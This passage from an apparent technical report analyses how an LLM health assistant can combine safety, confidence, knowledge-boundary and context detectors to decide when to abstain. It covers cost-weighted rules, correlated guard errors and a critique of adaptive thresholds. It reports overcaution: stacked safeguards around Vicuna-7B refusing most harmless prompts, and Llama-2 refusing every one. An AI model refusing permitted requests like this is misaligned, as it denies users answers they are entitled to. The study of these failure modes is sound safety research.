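The table sets both constants to 0.2. The chance of error then has a weight of 0.6, the density ratio has a weight of 0.2, and the system abstains when their weighted sum exceeds 0.2.

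| Chance of error | Density ratio | Cost from error | Cost from unfamiliarity | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | answer |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | answer |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.31 | abstain |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | abstain |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | abstain |

The rule allows an answer with a 25% chance of error if the input is clearly familiar, and an answer to an input with a density ratio of 0.8 if the answer is certain. When both values occur together, answering has a higher expected cost than abstaining. A veto with a separate threshold for each signal, set where that signal alone would bring the expected cost of answering to 0.2 (an error chance of one third and a density ratio of 1), would allow an answer to the input in the third row.

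Each signal adds a cost that is zero at its best possible value and never negative, so a good value on one signal can't cancel a bad value on the other. Small costs from the two signals can add up to enough to abstain, and a large enough cost from either signal is sufficient by itself.

The weighted average that passed the forged-prescription draft was also a weighted sum of risks, but the safety detector's weight of 0.25 was below the risk threshold of 0.30, so that detector could not block the draft on its own. In the table, the chance of error has a weight of 0.6 and the threshold is 0.2, so a high enough chance of error can force abstention by itself.

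The lemma can also remove a veto. With $c_{\text{in}} = 0.4$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.3$, a wrong answer to a familiar input costs 0.3 and abstaining costs 0.4. The system would then answer a clearly familiar question even if its answer was certain to be wrong, because abstaining would cost more. A designer who finds this absurd should choose different costs.

### Using estimates in place of true probabilities

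The true probabilities in the lemma are unknown, so Narasimhan and colleagues replace them with estimates. They use the classifier's highest probability for the first term and an existing familiarity score for the density ratio. They also prove an upper bound on the resulting extra cost, based on how far the estimates are from the true values.

Experiments compared this additive rule with SIRC, an earlier method that multiplies transformed versions of the two scores. SIRC doesn't have the form of the optimal rule, so in theory it can make worse decisions. The experiments used image classifiers, with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. They measured the cost of errors among the answered images, averaged over different rates of abstention.

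On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the additive rule beat SIRC on every set of unfamiliar images when both methods used one particular familiarity score. For example, when the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, the additive rule had a cost of 0.223 and SIRC had a cost of 0.295.

The result reversed on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. With the same familiarity score, the additive rule was worse than SIRC on all eight sets of unfamiliar images, but with a different score it was better on five. Narasimhan and colleagues attribute the poor results to familiarity scores that don't detect some kinds of unfamiliar image. The optimal formula needs accurate estimates to work well, and because a density ratio has no upper limit, one bad estimate can force an abstention.

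Designers who can't specify exact costs can instead set a limit on the share of requests the system may decline to answer, along with the relative cost of answering an unfamiliar input. In their experiments, Narasimhan and colleagues set that relative cost at 0.75 and varied the share of requests declined.

A language model needs different estimates from an image classifier, which picks from a fixed list of labels. A language model's draft answer is free text, so a calibrated confidence detector would have to estimate its chance of error, and the knowledge-boundary detector would have to supply something like the density ratio. The image experiments don't show how well either substitution would work.

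### Four detectors and four costs

The same accounting extends to the health assistant's four detectors. If the pass scores are calibrated, $1 - s_i$ is the chance that the draft has fault $i$. Let $C_i$ be the cost of passing a draft with that fault and $A$ a flat cost for abstaining. The rule is:

$$\text{abstain if } \sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i\,(1 - s_i) > A.$$

Expected costs add up whether or not the faults are independent. But the sum is correct only if the harms themselves add up and each score reflects all the available evidence about its fault. The confidence and knowledge-boundary detectors can violate the first condition, because both can respond to the same wrong answer, and the sum would then count its harm twice.

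Suppose abstaining costs 1, and passing a draft costs 20 if it is harmful, 5 if it is wrong, 5 if the question lies beyond the model's knowledge, and 1 if the draft is unsuited to the setting. The table applies the rule to the four drafts from the previous comparison and to a fifth.

| Safety | Confidence | Knowledge boundary | Context | Expected cost of passing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
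| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 18.55 | abstain |
| 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 6.13 | abstain |
| 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 8.68 | abstain |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.61 | answer |
| 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 6.31 | abstain |

The last two drafts have the same four scores in a different order, so their plain averages, geometric means and lowest scores are identical. None of these measures separates a tolerable 31% chance of an awkward tone from an intolerable 31% chance of harm.

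This rule is a form of weighted aggregation in which each weight is the cost of a miss. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.65, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.03, and the threshold on the weighted average is 0.97. A safety score below 0.95 is therefore enough to withhold a draft whatever the other scores are, and so is a confidence or knowledge-boundary score below 0.80. The context detector cannot withhold a draft on its own. The weighted average in the forged-prescription example failed largely because its threshold of 0.70 was far too low for a system in which harmful answers are so costly.

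### Weights for yes-or-no flags

Many detectors report only whether they flag a draft. Engineers have studied how to combine such reports since the 1980s, mainly for networks of sensors that send their results to a central computer. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard solution, the Chair–Varshney rule, which weights each report by how strongly it favours one conclusion over the other.

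Let $d_i$ be the chance that detector $i$ flags a faulty draft and $f_i$ the chance that it flags a sound one. A flag multiplies the odds of a fault by the likelihood ratio $d_i/f_i$, and the absence of a flag multiplies them by $(1-d_i)/(1-f_i)$. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\Lambda = \sum_{\text{flagged}} \ln\frac{d_i}{f_i} + \sum_{\text{not flagged}} \ln\frac{1-d_i}{1-f_i}.$$

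The system abstains when $\Lambda$ exceeds a threshold that depends on how common faults are and what each error costs. Rahaman and Khan (2017), in *On Generalized Optimal Hard Decision Fusion*, set out these costs explicitly. In the terms used here, the threshold is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{sound}) \times A}{P(\text{faulty}) \times M},$$

where $A$ is again the cost of a false abstention and $M$ the cost of a miss.

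A detector that flags 80% of faulty drafts and 5% of sound ones has a likelihood ratio of 16 when it flags and 0.21 when it doesn't. In natural logs, a flag adds 2.77 to the total and the absence of a flag subtracts 1.56. This rule therefore treats the absence of a flag as evidence that the draft is sound, whereas the veto ignores it.

An unconditional veto is justified for a detector that never raises a false alarm. The weight of a detector's flag grows without limit as its false-alarm rate approaches zero, so at zero no number of clearances from other detectors could outweigh it. Similarly, a clearance from a detector that never missed a fault would override every flag. A detector that flags sound and faulty drafts equally often gets a weight of zero.

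The Chair–Varshney rule is optimal only if the error rates are known and the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that among faulty drafts, and separately among sound ones, knowing one detector's report doesn't help predict another's. Real detectors' reports are often not independent in this way. Even when both conditions hold, the rule is optimal only among rules that use flags instead of full scores.

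If all the detectors have the same error rates, only the number of flags matters. With $K$ flags from four detectors like the one above, the total is $2.77K - 1.56(4-K)$. If faulty and sound drafts are equally common and the two errors have equal costs, the threshold is zero. The total exceeds it when $K > 1.44$, so the best rule is to abstain when at least two detectors flag the draft. Rahaman and Khan give the general formula for the number of flags required.

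When detectors are unequal, the designer has to decide whether to abstain for each pattern of flags. Four detectors can produce 16 patterns, and a rule is a list of the patterns on which the system abstains, so there are 65,536 possible rules. If the only aim is to minimise expected cost, the designer can decide each pattern separately. If the total false-alarm rate is also limited, the decisions depend on each other, because abstaining on one pattern leaves less room for false alarms on the others.

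Rahaman and Khan show that this is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. For 11 detectors, their method takes about 61 million steps, compared with roughly $10^{616}$ for checking every rule. For four detectors, both approaches are quick.

### One fault or four

The same flag can mean very different things depending on what the other detectors look for. The health assistant receives 1,000 questions, 900 sound and 100 faulty. Each detector flags 80% of the faults it targets and 5% of everything else.

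First, suppose all 100 faulty questions have the same fault and all four detectors test for it. About 154 of the sound questions get exactly one flag, but only 2.6 of the faulty ones do. When a question gets exactly one flag, there is therefore only a 1.6% chance that abstaining is right. Each of the other three detectors would have caught the fault 80% of the time, so the lack of flags from them is strong evidence that the question is sound.

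In the original example, each detector checks for a different fault. A lone flag still appears on 154 sound questions, but also on 71 faulty ones, so abstaining has a 32% chance of being right. The other three detectors were unlikely to flag this fault anyway, so the lack of flags from them is only weak evidence that the question is sound.

The Chair–Varshney formula doesn't fit this second case directly, because the flags are independent only for a given kind of fault. Using each detector's average rate over all 100 faulty questions, 23.75%, the formula gives a chance of 21% instead of 32%. The correct method is to calculate each kind of fault separately and add the results.

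The next table gives the chance of a fault for each number of flags and the cost ratio $M/A$ above which abstaining has the lower expected cost.

| Flags | Chance of a fault: all detectors look for one fault | Abstain if $M/A$ exceeds | Chance of a fault: each detector looks for its own | Abstain if $M/A$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 4,580 | 2.3% | 43 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 60 | 32% | 2.2 |
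| 2 | 56% | 0.8 | 47% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.01 | 57% | 0.7 |

When each of the four detectors looks for a different fault, abstaining if any of them raises a flag has the lowest expected cost, provided a miss is between about 2.2 and 43 times as bad as a false abstention. When all four look for the same fault, abstaining only if at least two raise a flag has the lowest expected cost, provided a miss is between 0.8 and 60 times as bad as a false abstention.

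Choosing the wrong rule greatly increases the total cost. Suppose each false abstention has a cost of 1 and each miss a cost of 10. With four detectors of one fault, the total cost is 169 under the veto and 40 when two flags are required. With one detector for each fault, the total is 338 under the veto and 897 when two flags are required. Answering everything would result in a total cost of 1,000.

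The second case also assumes that every kind of miss costs the same. With the costs from the earlier table (20 for harm, 5 for a wrong answer, 5 for a question beyond the model's knowledge, 1 for an unsuitable tone and 1 for abstaining), the expected cost of passing a draft with a lone flag is:

- 6.1 if the safety detector raised it
- 1.6 if the confidence or knowledge-boundary detector raised it
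- 0.4 if the context detector raised it

The rule that minimises expected cost is then to abstain if any of the first three detectors flags the draft. The context detector's flag never changes the decision, because the system should answer if it is the only flag and would abstain anyway if there is another. It might still be a useful reason to rewrite the draft.

### Learning the weights from graded answers

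The weights in a weighted sum can come from a model of the detectors' errors (as in the Chair–Varshney rule), from labelled examples or from a designer's judgement. Abdelkader and colleagues call weights "heuristic" only when they are based on neither a model nor data.

Logistic regression is a common way to learn weights from examples. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total to a probability with the logistic function. Given enough examples of the four detectors that look for one fault, it would learn a weight of 4.33 for each flag (2.77 plus 1.56) and a constant of −8.43. One flag then gives a total of −4.10, which converts to a probability of 1.6%, as in the table. The result is the probability of a fault, so the designer can compare it directly with the bar from Chow's rule.

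The best evidence for using learned weights with language models comes from Chauhan and colleagues, who combined confidence scores to detect wrong answers. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on nine data sets covering mathematics, factual questions, reading comprehension, Python programming and paragraphs about rivers and edible mushrooms. For each question, they generated ten extra answers to measure consistency. They trained each combination on up to 70% of the questions and tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this with 25 random splits.

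Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the short answers against reference answers, and the code was graded with test cases. Two people checked 400 of the short-answer grades and agreed with Gemini on 98.8% and 96.2% of them, and with each other on 97.5%. Grading errors are therefore unlikely to explain the short-answer results.

The best combination beat the best single score in 30 of 32 settings. It lost once, by 0.01 on a mathematics set, and tied once, on factual questions. The comparison gave the single scores an advantage, but Chauhan and colleagues also reported the best of four combination methods in each setting, which favours the combinations.

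The four methods differed in where they worked and how much data they needed. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

| Method | Where it did well | Graded answers needed to level off |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | long answers; some factual questions | 100–200 |
| Logistic regression | competitive everywhere | usually 200–300 |
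| Random forest | short answers, especially mathematics | 300–500 |
| Gradient boosting | some short answers | 300–500 |

Chauhan and colleagues recommend logistic regression as the best overall balance. Gradient boosting sometimes got worse with more data. For GPT-4o-mini's claims about rivers, for example, the chance that gradient boosting ranked a true claim above a false one fell from 0.674 to 0.663 as the training set grew.

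This recommendation conflicts with an earlier result from Bouchard and Chauhan, who also tried logistic regression but found that most of the individual scores beat it, so they reported only a weighted average. The two studies used different language models, questions and sets of scores, so the reversal has no single obvious cause. This is a reason to test more than one method on local data.

Adding scores can also make a combination worse. On one set of factual questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a combination of scores computed from the answer text alone reached 0.857, while the best combination that also used token probabilities and self-assessment reached 0.822.

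Learned weights mostly still worked on a new data set. Chauhan and colleagues trained combinations on one data set and tested them on another from the same field, such as a second set of mathematics problems. The transferred combination beat the best single score in 23 of 28 settings, tied in 2 and lost in 3, each time by no more than 0.02. It scored at most 0.03 below a combination trained on the second data set. They didn't test transfer between fields or between language models, where the losses could be much larger.

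Calibration also improved, which matters more for a rule that minimises expected cost than ranking does. The best combination's calibration error was at most 0.06 in every setting, and lower than any single score's in 29 of the 32. That is good enough for a threshold of 20%, which is the right one when a miss is as bad as four false abstentions. If a miss is as bad as 49 false abstentions, the threshold is 2%, and an average error of a few percentage points could be larger than that.

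All of these tests concern only wrong answers, so they don't help decide how to trade harm against tone. For each kind of fault, the health assistant could use a learned combination of scores to produce one probability, for example by merging several confidence scores into a probability of error. It could then weight the four probabilities by their costs.

Examples of the other faults would be harder to collect. Gains appeared with as few as 100 graded answers, the smallest training set for the short questions, but even the most accurate model in that study got 6% of its answers wrong on the easiest data set. Only 2.5% of the health assistant's questions are harmful, so 100 graded questions would include two or three harmful ones, and finding 100 harmful ones would mean grading about 4,000.

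A designer could instead write or search for harmful examples, and train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless questions. Logistic regression would then greatly overestimate how common harmful questions are. To correct for the true rate of 1 in 40, the designer would have to lower the model's constant term by $\ln 39$, about 3.7.

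## Statistical dependence between detectors

Most of the calculations for the health assistant multiply the detectors' error rates, including the estimate that its veto withholds 18.5% of good answers. Multiplying is correct only if the detectors' errors are independent. In practice, detectors often make mistakes on the same drafts, so estimates that assume independence can be far off.

### What "independent" can mean

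A designer might call detectors independent for any of these reasons:

- The system computes their scores separately, so no detector's output feeds into another's.
- They measure different things, such as harm and tone.
- Their errors are unrelated among sound drafts and, separately, among faulty ones.

Multiplying detectors' error rates is justified only if their errors are unrelated. The Chair–Varshney rule requires the same condition, called conditional independence. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) defines it for classifiers as zero correlation between their errors within each true label. *Prevalence of respiratory disease in Irish preweaned dairy calves*, which compares two ways of detecting illness, takes it to mean that the two results are associated only because both depend on the animal's true condition.

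Detectors that run separately and measure different things can still err together. Two guard models on separate servers may have learned from the same mislabelled examples. The question "How much chocolate will kill my dog?" could trigger both a safety detector and a tone detector because of the word "kill". Sharma and colleagues write that each of their detectors "independently evaluates a distinct risk axis". This means that the detectors run separately and measure different things, but their errors may still be related.

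Agreement between detectors doesn't prove that their errors are related, because correct decisions also make them agree. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong, two detectors each flag 80% of the wrong drafts and 5% of the sound ones, and their errors are unrelated. Across all drafts, their flags have a correlation of 0.46, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means perfect agreement. Within either group alone, the correlation is 0. To check whether errors are related, a designer therefore has to calculate the correlation separately for wrong and sound drafts.

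Researchers often assume conditional independence for convenience, although *Comparison of the likelihood ratios of two diagnostic tests* (2024) says that the assumption is not normally realistic. The standard model of a sensor network that Abdelkader and colleagues describe makes this assumption. In *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) explain that medical researchers often make it too, because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers usually don't report how their tests depend on others. The published scores for guard models also lack information about dependence, since each score describes one guard alone.

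### The chance that two detectors err together

Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be two detectors' error rates on one group of drafts, either all sound or all faulty, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors in that group. The chance that both err on the same draft is

$$P(\text{both err}) = e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}.$$

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this identity to analyse combinations of safeguards around a language model. It is exact for any two yes-or-no errors. The product $e_1 e_2$ is the probability that both errors occur if they are independent, and the covariance term corrects for any dependence between them.

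Suppose two safety guards each miss 20% of harmful drafts, and either guard can veto a draft. A harmful draft then gets through only when both guards miss it. If their misses are uncorrelated, this happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, it happens 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of the time, three times as often.

Suppose each of the two detectors also flags 5% of sound drafts. Under a veto rule, the system abstains if either detector flags the draft, so its false-abstention rate is the sum of the two rates minus their overlap. If the detectors' flags on sound drafts are uncorrelated, the overlap is 0.25% and the system withholds 9.75% of sound drafts; if the correlation is 0.5, the overlap is 2.6% and it withholds 7.4%.

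| Correlation | Harmful drafts that both guards miss | Sound drafts that the veto withholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 9.75% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 8.6% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 7.4% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% |

Correlation thus raises a veto's misses and lowers its false abstentions. The effects reverse for a rule that abstains only when both guards flag. As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.5, that rule's misses fall from 36% to 28% and its false abstentions rise from 0.25% to 2.6%.

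The net effect on a veto depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false abstention. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are harmful and a miss is as bad as ten false abstentions. The errors of one guard alone are then as bad as 245 false abstentions. Adding the other guard lowers this total to 128 if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 186 if the correlation is 0.5, which halves the benefit. With a correlation of 1, the extra guard changes nothing.

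The next table shows how the two guards handle 100 harmful drafts at a correlation of 0.5. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) uses such tables to compare language models, with the term "double-fault rate" for the share of cases in which both err. The two guards have a double-fault rate of 12% here.

| | Guard B flags | Guard B misses |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A flags | 72 | 8 |
| Guard A misses | 8 | 12 |

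Guard B catches 90% of the harmful drafts that guard A catches, but only 8 of the 20 that guard A misses. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same pattern in medicine, where the second of two positively dependent tests detects fewer of the cases the first one missed. A designer who already has guard A should therefore expect guard B to catch 40% of the remaining harmful drafts rather than the 80% in its published results.

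### Evidence from a repeated medical test

Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, show how far two real tests can depart from independence. They took records of 1,309 patients with symptoms who had taken a stool test for bowel cancer twice, and combined the two results with the OR rule, which works like a veto. The predictions in the table use only the accuracy of the first test.

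| | Cancers missed | Patients without cancer flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 10% | 9.9% |
| Either test, predicted with no correlation | 1% | 18.9% |
| Either test, predicted with a correlation of 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.4% |
| Either test, measured | 10% | 13.6% |

The repeat test caught no additional cancers but added false alarms. The result for false alarms is fairly reliable because it comes from 1,299 patients without cancer, among whom the two tests had a correlation of 0.48. The result for misses is much less reliable because only ten patients had cancer, and the 10% miss rate reflects a single person whom both tests missed.

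Two runs of the same test are likely to be highly correlated, so two different detectors may overlap less. But when their error rates differ, the correlation can be low even if the overlap is large. If one guard misses 20% of harmful drafts and another misses 5%, the correlation between their misses is only 0.46 even when the first guard misses every draft that the second misses. For this reason, Alotaibi and Ahmed warn against comparing correlations between pairs with different error rates.

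### Limits when the correlation is unknown

If a designer knows only each detector's own error rate, the combined rate has a possible range. Böttcher and colleagues give the limits for any number of tests, known as the Boole–Fréchet inequalities. For a veto with individual false-flag rates $f_i$, the total false-abstention rate $F$ satisfies

$$\max_i f_i \;\le\; F \;\le\; \min\Bigl(1, \sum_i f_i\Bigr).$$

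With four detectors at 5% each, the combined false abstention rate is between 5% and 20%. It is 5% if all four flag the same sound questions and 20% if no two ever flag the same one. For the health assistant's 900 sound questions, the range is 45 to 180 false abstentions. The estimate for unrelated errors is 167, near the top of that range, so dependence could make false abstentions much less frequent than estimated but only slightly more frequent.

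The same inequalities also limit how often all the detectors miss a fault, a rate that can look dangerously low if their errors are assumed to be independent. If four detectors look for the same fault and each misses 20% of faulty drafts, independent errors would let only 0.16% of those drafts through. The true figure could be as high as 20%, because all four could miss the same drafts.

Correlated errors do less harm when each detector looks for a different fault, as in the health assistant, because the veto relies mainly on the one relevant detector. That detector alone catches 80% of the faults, so the veto's miss rate, which was 17% with unrelated errors, can't exceed 20%.

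Fanshawe and colleagues recommend recalculating the result for several plausible correlations when the correlation has not been measured. Measuring it requires running every detector on the same labelled drafts, many of them faulty. If 12 of 100 harmful drafts get past both guards, the 95% confidence interval for their joint miss rate runs from about 7% to 20%. Even if each guard were known to miss exactly 20% of harmful drafts, that interval would allow correlations from about 0.2 to almost 1.

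### Why errors coincide

Detectors that work in similar ways tend to make similar mistakes. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* argues that conditional independence is a reasonable assumption only for medical tests with different biological foundations. Otherwise, each positive result is hard to treat as separate evidence.

Böttcher and colleagues measured the dependence between nine COVID-19 antibody tests, compared in 36 pairs. Among infected people, both tests in a pair were positive on average about 1.42 times as often as they would be if their errors were unrelated. For two tests that each detect 60% of infections, this would mean a correlation of about 0.63. Among uninfected people, the tests agreed about as often as expected with unrelated errors, but they raised so few false alarms that the rate of agreement could not have differed much.

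Some faults are also harder to detect than others, whatever method the detectors use. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) points out that tests that detect severe illness more easily than mild illness tend to succeed and fail together.

Suppose half of all harmful drafts are blatant and half are subtle. Two guards each catch all the blatant drafts and 60% of the subtle ones, and their errors on the subtle ones are independent. Each guard misses 20% of all harmful drafts, and 16% of the subtle ones, or 8% of the total, get past both. That is twice the 4% given by multiplying the two overall miss rates. Changing one guard's training data wouldn't help if the same drafts were still hard for it to catch. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that safeguards' failures overlap, and that much of the overlap reflects differences in how readily the model produces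 each kind of harmful answer.

Errors can also be negatively correlated when each detector finds cases the others miss. The health assistant is an example if we group all 100 faulty questions together. Each detector flags 23.75% of them, mostly those with its own fault, and the flags of any two detectors have a correlation of −0.19. Multiplying the overall miss rates gives an expected catch of 66 of the 100 faults for the veto, but it catches 83.

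### Evidence counted twice

Under a veto rule, the system abstains if any detector raises a flag, so a second flag raised for the same reason doesn't change the decision. A weighted sum adds the detectors' scores, so it can count the same evidence twice.

Sharma and colleagues' detectors could overlap in this way. The confidence detector uses the probabilities of the words in the model's output, and the knowledge-boundary detector relies partly on signs of uncertainty in a preliminary response. An unsure model may give its words lower probabilities and also write "I'm not certain". A confidence detector that uses another model to judge the draft might react to that phrase directly.

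Suppose the health assistant averages its four scores and answers if the average is at least 0.75. A user asks about a common painkiller, and the draft answer is correct but adds that the advice may differ for people with kidney disease. The table compares the scores without that caution, when both detectors react to it, and when only the confidence detector does.

| Draft | Safety | Confidence | Knowledge boundary | Context | Average | Decision |
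|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedging | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | answer |
| Hedging lowers two scores | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.73 | abstain |
| Hedging lowers one score | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 | answer |

Each detector has a weight of 0.25, but hedging has a combined weight of 0.5 because it affects two of them. The designer did not choose this combined weight, and here it causes a false abstention. The scores are invented. In a real system, the size of the effect would depend on how often the two detectors respond to the same words.

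Double counting also distorts rules that treat flags as evidence and multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose 1% of drafts are wrong and two detectors each flag 80% of wrong drafts and 5% of sound ones, so that each flag multiplies the odds of a fault by 16. One flag raises the chance of a fault from 1% to 14%. The chance after two flags depends on the correlation:

- 72% if the errors are unrelated
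- 22% if the correlation is 0.5 among both wrong and sound drafts
- 14% if one detector merely repeats the other

If a miss is as bad as four false abstentions, the system should abstain when the chance that answering would be a miss is above 20%. A rule that assumes the detectors' errors are independent would calculate a 72% chance and abstain. If the detectors were copies of each other, the true chance would be 14%, and answering would be the better choice.

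Shared errors also reduce the benefit of averaging. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) notes that if several classifiers' estimation errors are perfectly correlated, combining them is no better than using one. The four weak detectors that each caught 26% of wrong drafts caught 64% together when their errors were independent. If each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, both among sound drafts and among wrong ones, the sum catches only 35% at the same false-alarm rate.

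A designer can avoid much of the double counting by fitting all the weights together. If two scores are identical, logistic regression can split between them the weight that either would get alone. Weights calculated for each detector separately, from its own error rates, can't adjust for the overlap. In a loss-based decision rule, merging the confidence and knowledge-boundary scores into one probability of error avoids counting the same wrong answer twice.

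### Safeguards that alter the prompt

Even a perfect measurement of correlation can give the wrong total if one safeguard changes another's input. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this effect with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023. Two were filters on the prompt's wording, one was a guard model, and two were classifiers that read the model's internal activations. The other two were a system prompt that encouraged refusal and a method that made several slightly altered copies of the request and chose a response by majority vote.

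A harmless prompt counted as a false refusal if a safeguard blocked it or the model itself refused. One set had 100 harmless counterparts to harmful prompts, and the other had 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of unnecessary refusals. Ordinary questions would probably lead to fewer refusals than either set.

| Share of harmless prompts refused | 100 matched prompts | 400 OR-Bench prompts |
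|---|---|---|
| Model with no safeguards | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Safeguard with the most refusals, alone | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Predicted from the safeguards measured singly | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Predicted if their refusals were independent | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| All seven safeguards together, measured | 0.83 | 0.995 |

The prediction of 0.60 is the share of prompts that at least one safeguard refused when tested alone. It is lower than the 0.81 predicted if refusals were independent, because the safeguards often refused the same prompts. Some of this overlap comes from the model itself, which refused 8 of the 100 prompts without any safeguards. If those 8 refusals are common to every safeguard and only the additional ones are independent, the prediction falls from 0.81 to about 0.68.

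The assembled system refused the 60 prompts that at least one safeguard had refused alone, and 23 more that none had. Correlation can't explain those 23, because the count of 60 already accounts for overlap between safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute them to the system prompt and the voting component, which change how the model generates its answer and together caused refusals that neither had caused separately. The classifiers were then reading activations from this altered generation process. The measured rate is close to the prediction for independence only because the extra refusals happened to offset the overlap.

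A repeat with Llama-2, another old model, couldn't test the explanation because Llama-2 refused half of the matched prompts even without safeguards. With all seven safeguards, it refused every harmless prompt in both sets.

The same could happen to the health assistant. For example, an instruction to be cautious about medicines could change its drafts and therefore its confidence and context scores. A log-only test of the whole veto would miss such effects unless every component that changes the prompt or the draft stayed active.

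## Thresholds that change with the domain and the user

With a fixed threshold, a system applies the same standard to a question about a child's dose of paracetamol as to a request for a ghost story. Sharma and colleagues, whose system has the same four detectors as the health assistant, raise each threshold in risky domains and lower it for users with a good record. They report that this reduces both false abstentions and misses. But their formulas, settings and results conflict in several places, so the results are weak evidence for adjusting thresholds this way.

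### Five scores and a moving threshold

The safety score is the plain average of three checks on the request: one for listed keywords ($k$), one for sentiment ($\sigma$) and one for suspicious patterns of text ($p$). The confidence score combines perplexity, entropy ($H$) and the variance of the token probabilities:

$$s_{\text{safety}} = \frac{k + \sigma + p}{3}, \qquad s_{\text{conf}} = 0.4\,\text{perplexity} + 0.3\,H + 0.3\,\text{variance}.$$

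The other two pass scores have no published formula. The knowledge-boundary detector looks for years, recent events and signs of doubt in a preliminary response. The context detector compares the draft's tone and formality with what the domain requires.

The repetition detector converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and takes the highest cosine similarity between the new draft and any recent reply. Its threshold is fixed and defaults to 0.9. Like each of the other four detectors, it can make the system abstain on its own.

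The thresholds for the first four detectors depend on the domain $c$ and the user $u$:

$$\tau(c,u) = \tau_{\text{base}} + \alpha \cdot \text{sensitivity}(c) - \beta \cdot \text{trust}(u).$$

The domain adjustments are +0.15 for medicine, +0.12 for finance, +0.05 for education, −0.05 for casual talk and −0.10 for creative writing. The base safety threshold of 0.8 becomes 0.95 in medicine and 0.70 in creative writing. Sharma and colleagues work out only these safety examples. Applying the same adjustments to the other three detectors, as the table does, is an assumption. The table also leaves out trust.

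| Domain | Safety | Confidence | Knowledge boundary | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Finance | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Education | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Casual | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Creative writing | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The ibuprofen draft's scores of 0.93, 0.74, 0.35 and 0.82 raised one flag at the base thresholds, but they raise all four at the medical thresholds.

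### What the formulas do if read literally

The confidence score rises as the model becomes less certain, so the system must reverse it before applying the threshold rule. If the model gives every token it writes a probability of 1, perplexity is 1 and entropy and variance are 0. The unreversed score is then 0.4, below the base threshold of 0.7, so the system withholds the draft. If the model instead splits probability equally between two words at every step, perplexity is 2, entropy is 0.69 and variance is 0. The unreversed score is then 1.01, and the draft passes even at the medical threshold.

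On this reading, the detector withholds the drafts with the highest model confidence and passes those with the lowest. Sharma and colleagues write that they normalise the detectors' outputs to comparable scales, but they don't explain how. The normalisation might include reversing the score.

If the keyword and pattern checks in the safety formula each give 0 for a match and 1 for no match, a single keyword match limits the average to 0.67. That is below the threshold in every domain, so a thriller writer who uses a listed word is treated as strictly as a patient who uses the same word.

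If neither check finds a match, the score is $(2+\sigma)/3$, and only sentiment can change the decision. A medical query needs a sentiment score of at least 0.85 to pass, while a creative writing query needs only 0.10. A frightened patient's message could easily fall below the medical threshold because of its tone. Graded keyword scores would work better, but Sharma and colleagues don't specify whether they use them.

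### Results that don't match the settings

Sharma and colleagues compared the moving thresholds with a static version that sets every threshold to 0.6. They tested both on prompts labelled as medical, educational, casual or creative.

| Result | Static thresholds | Adaptive thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| False abstentions | 15 | 3 |
| False-abstention rate, medicine | 15% | 2% |
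| False-abstention rate, creative writing | 25% | 3% |

The first three rows are consistent with each other if the set had 55 or 56 unsafe prompts and the adaptive version caught ten more of them than the static one, so the test was small. If the domain rates are based on the same 15 and 3 false abstentions, each of the two lower rates comes from a single prompt, and one more mistake in either domain would have doubled its rate.

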